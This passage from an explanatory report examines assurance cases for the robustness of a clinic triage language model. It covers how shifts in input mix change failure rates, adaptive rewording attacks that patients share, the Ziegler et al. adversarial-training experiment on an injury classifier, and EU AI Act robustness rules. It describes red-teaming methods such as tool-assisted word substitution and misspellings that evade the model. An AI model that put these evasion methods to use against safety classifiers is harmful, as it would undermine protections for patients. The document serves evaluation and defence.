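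A change in the operational profile can make a rate claim false even if the model stays the same. Suppose the clinic's model misses 0.5 in 100,000 typed emergencies and 20 in 100,000 dictated ones. If 1% of emergencies are dictated, the overall rate is about 0.7 in 100,000 and the claim holds. If dictation rises to 10%, the rate is about 2.5 in 100,000 and the claim fails. In a real evaluation cited by Zhao, GPT-4o scored 90.9% on one reading test and 55.2% on another, so its expected accuracy for a particular user depends heavily on that user's mix of the two kinds of task.

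A change in the mix of messages affects worst-case evidence less than average-case evidence. An edit that flips the model's output on a message still flips it, and a certificate for a message remains valid, however rare the message becomes. But robust accuracy is an average over messages, as Gilmer and colleagues point out, so it could fall if the clinic starts to receive shorter messages with smaller margins.

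Updating the model affects all of this evidence, including known flips. Zhao adds that the version covered by a claim includes the system prompt, the filters and the documents the model can look up, so changing any of them may also call for a new assessment.

Failures across a large number of users are easy to estimate if the users' inputs are independent. *Evaluating LLM Safety Under Repeated Inference via Accelerated Prompt Stress Testing* (2026) multiplies the failure probability by the number of queries to get the expected number of failures. For example, a national service that received two million emergencies a year and missed one in 100,000 would miss about 20 a year. The paper calls this a first approximation that doesn't model adaptive or adversarial use.

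People adapt by retrying and by sharing what works. If each new wording has a 1% chance of getting a routine message labelled as an emergency, a patient who tries 100 wordings has a 63% chance of success. Once the patient shares the successful wording, the next person may need only one attempt. The 1% average is correct only for people who don't know that wording.

Retrying can also help honest patients. Someone who gets no reply to a message about chest pain may write again, which gives the model a second chance to catch it. If misses were independent, two in a row would be extremely rare. But the same person will probably describe the same symptoms in similar words, so the model may well miss the second message for the same reason.

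A random sample of past messages therefore can't support the opponent claim. A worst-case search with no limit on effort isn't much better, because almost any model will fail eventually. The clinic needs to state how many attempts an opponent gets and how the app handles repeated messages. A limit of five messages an hour might protect the clinic better than a more robust model would, as long as it doesn't block real emergencies.

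### An experiment that measured both

In *Adversarial training for high-stakes reliability*, Ziegler, Nix and colleagues (2022) measured how hard a classifier was to fool and how often it failed on ordinary inputs, before and after training it on successful attacks. Another model continued a story by a sentence, and the classifier was meant to reject any continuation in which someone was injured. It failed when it let one of these through.

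Human contractors wrote the attacks and could use any text, not just small edits, as long as other people agreed that it described an injury. Some used a tool that highlighted the most influential words and suggested replacements. The researchers then trained the classifier on the successful attacks and machine-made paraphrases of some of them.

| Measure | Before training on attacks | After |
|---|---|---|
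| Average time to find a failure with the tool | 13 minutes | 26 minutes |
| Average time to find a failure without the tool | 20 minutes | 44 minutes |
| Injuries missed in ordinary continuations | 2 of 2,447 | 2 of 2,447 |

The training doubled the effort an attacker needed but had no visible effect on ordinary failures. There were only two misses (three for a version trained on only some of the attacks), which is too few to show whether the ordinary failure rate changed. Two misses are compatible with a true rate anywhere from about 0.01% to 0.3%, so the training could have halved the rate undetected.

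The same test would be far too small to support the clinic's claim about a rate. Of the ordinary continuations, 2.4% contained an injury, so people would have to label about 12 million continuations to find 300,000 injuries.

The times are more useful for the claim about an opponent because they show how long an attack takes, but they depend on who is searching. Ziegler and colleagues found that members of their own team, using different methods, could produce more blatant failures than the contractors did. Also, 26 minutes is little protection against someone who can spend a few hours searching.

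The researchers achieved the low miss rate by making the classifier so strict that it also rejected about a quarter of harmless continuations. This did little damage in story writing, because the system could generate another sentence. But a clinic that treated a quarter of its non-urgent messages as emergencies might overwhelm its staff and delay care for real emergencies.

### Published assurance cases

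Few assurance cases for the robustness of language models spell out the evidence. Bueno Momcilovic, Balta and colleagues (2024), in *Developing Assurance Cases for Adversarial Robustness and Regulatory Compliance in LLMs*, sketch two, one for natural language and one for computer code. Their argument relies on five layers of protection: the user interface, input checks, the model's own training, output checks, and whatever happens to the output afterwards. A sixth layer monitors the others and records incidents. They don't claim that the model itself is robust.

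They expect some attacks to succeed and judge a case by how well the system handles them. A new attack is a counterclaim, which the developer must answer by adding a safeguard or narrowing the claim. For the clinic, the misspelling "chest pian" would be a reason to add a spelling check or a rule that sends doubtful messages to a nurse, and then test again.

One safeguard in the natural-language case is a filter that detects improbable text, which often catches strings found by automated search. At a clinic, it might also catch a badly typed message from someone in distress, so it should send the messages it flags to a person instead of rejecting them.

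The companion paper, *Towards Assurance of LLM Adversarial Robustness*, relies mostly on attack success rates as evidence. A database stores each rate with the model and attack type, so that the argument can change when new results arrive. All of this evidence comes from searching for inputs that make a model fail, and neither paper requires a failure rate under ordinary typing.

Bueno Momcilovic, Balta and colleagues also define an attack as any input that could lead to unintended output, including an honest user's mistake. This is convenient for designing safeguards, since a filter can work without information about the sender's motives. In an assurance argument, however, the definition hides an important difference, because we can estimate how often users make honest mistakes from past use, but not what an opponent will choose.

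Lee and colleagues offer reusable templates for harder situations, such as evaluation without known correct answers, models that change after release, and decisions that depend on a risk threshold. Sensitivity evidence can support a threshold decision only if it is in the same units as the threshold. A frontier model developer who promises a maximum rate of harmful replies needs a rate measured on realistic requests. A developer who argues that safeguards will stop a determined person needs a measure of effort, such as the minutes in Ziegler and colleagues' experiment.

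### Legal requirements and standards

The EU's AI Act makes a similar distinction between accidents and attacks. The Act's list of high-risk uses, as published on artificialintelligenceact.eu, includes "emergency healthcare patient triage systems", which could well cover the clinic's model. High-risk systems must meet the requirements of Article 15 of the Act, which the European Commission's *Article 15* page reproduces.

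Paragraph 4 requires a system to be as resilient as possible to errors, faults and inconsistencies, especially those that arise from its interaction with people. Typos are errors of this kind, so the system's failure rate on text with realistic typos would be natural evidence. Paragraph 5 requires resilience against outsiders who try to alter a system's outputs by exploiting its weaknesses. Where appropriate, providers must take measures against "inputs designed to cause the AI model to make a mistake", and the natural evidence for this is tests with edits found by searching for ones that make the model fail.

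The article requires providers to state the system's accuracy in the instructions for use, and it leaves the Commission to encourage benchmark development. It doesn't set a maximum failure rate, a neighbourhood size or a test method, so the article alone doesn't settle whether reporting accuracy on clean text is enough.

The technical standards meant to fill in the details are late. The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), which amends the Act, cites this delay as one reason for the changes. According to Data Protection Report's *The EU AI Act when does it become enforceable now* (2026), the obligations for systems on the high-risk list now apply from 2 December 2027, and those for AI built into regulated products from 2 August 2028.

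Existing standards emphasise different kinds of evidence. Levy and colleagues cite ARP 4754, a set of guidelines for civil aircraft, as an example of certification that requires measurable reliability. That requirement is a reason to estimate the share of inputs that fail. Part 2 of ISO/IEC 24029, an international series on assessing the robustness of neural networks, covers formal methods, which include certificates. Formal methods are difficult to apply even to small networks. Levy and colleagues tried to calculate exact failure rates for aircraft collision-avoidance networks of about 300 neurons, and the calculation hadn't finished after 24 hours.
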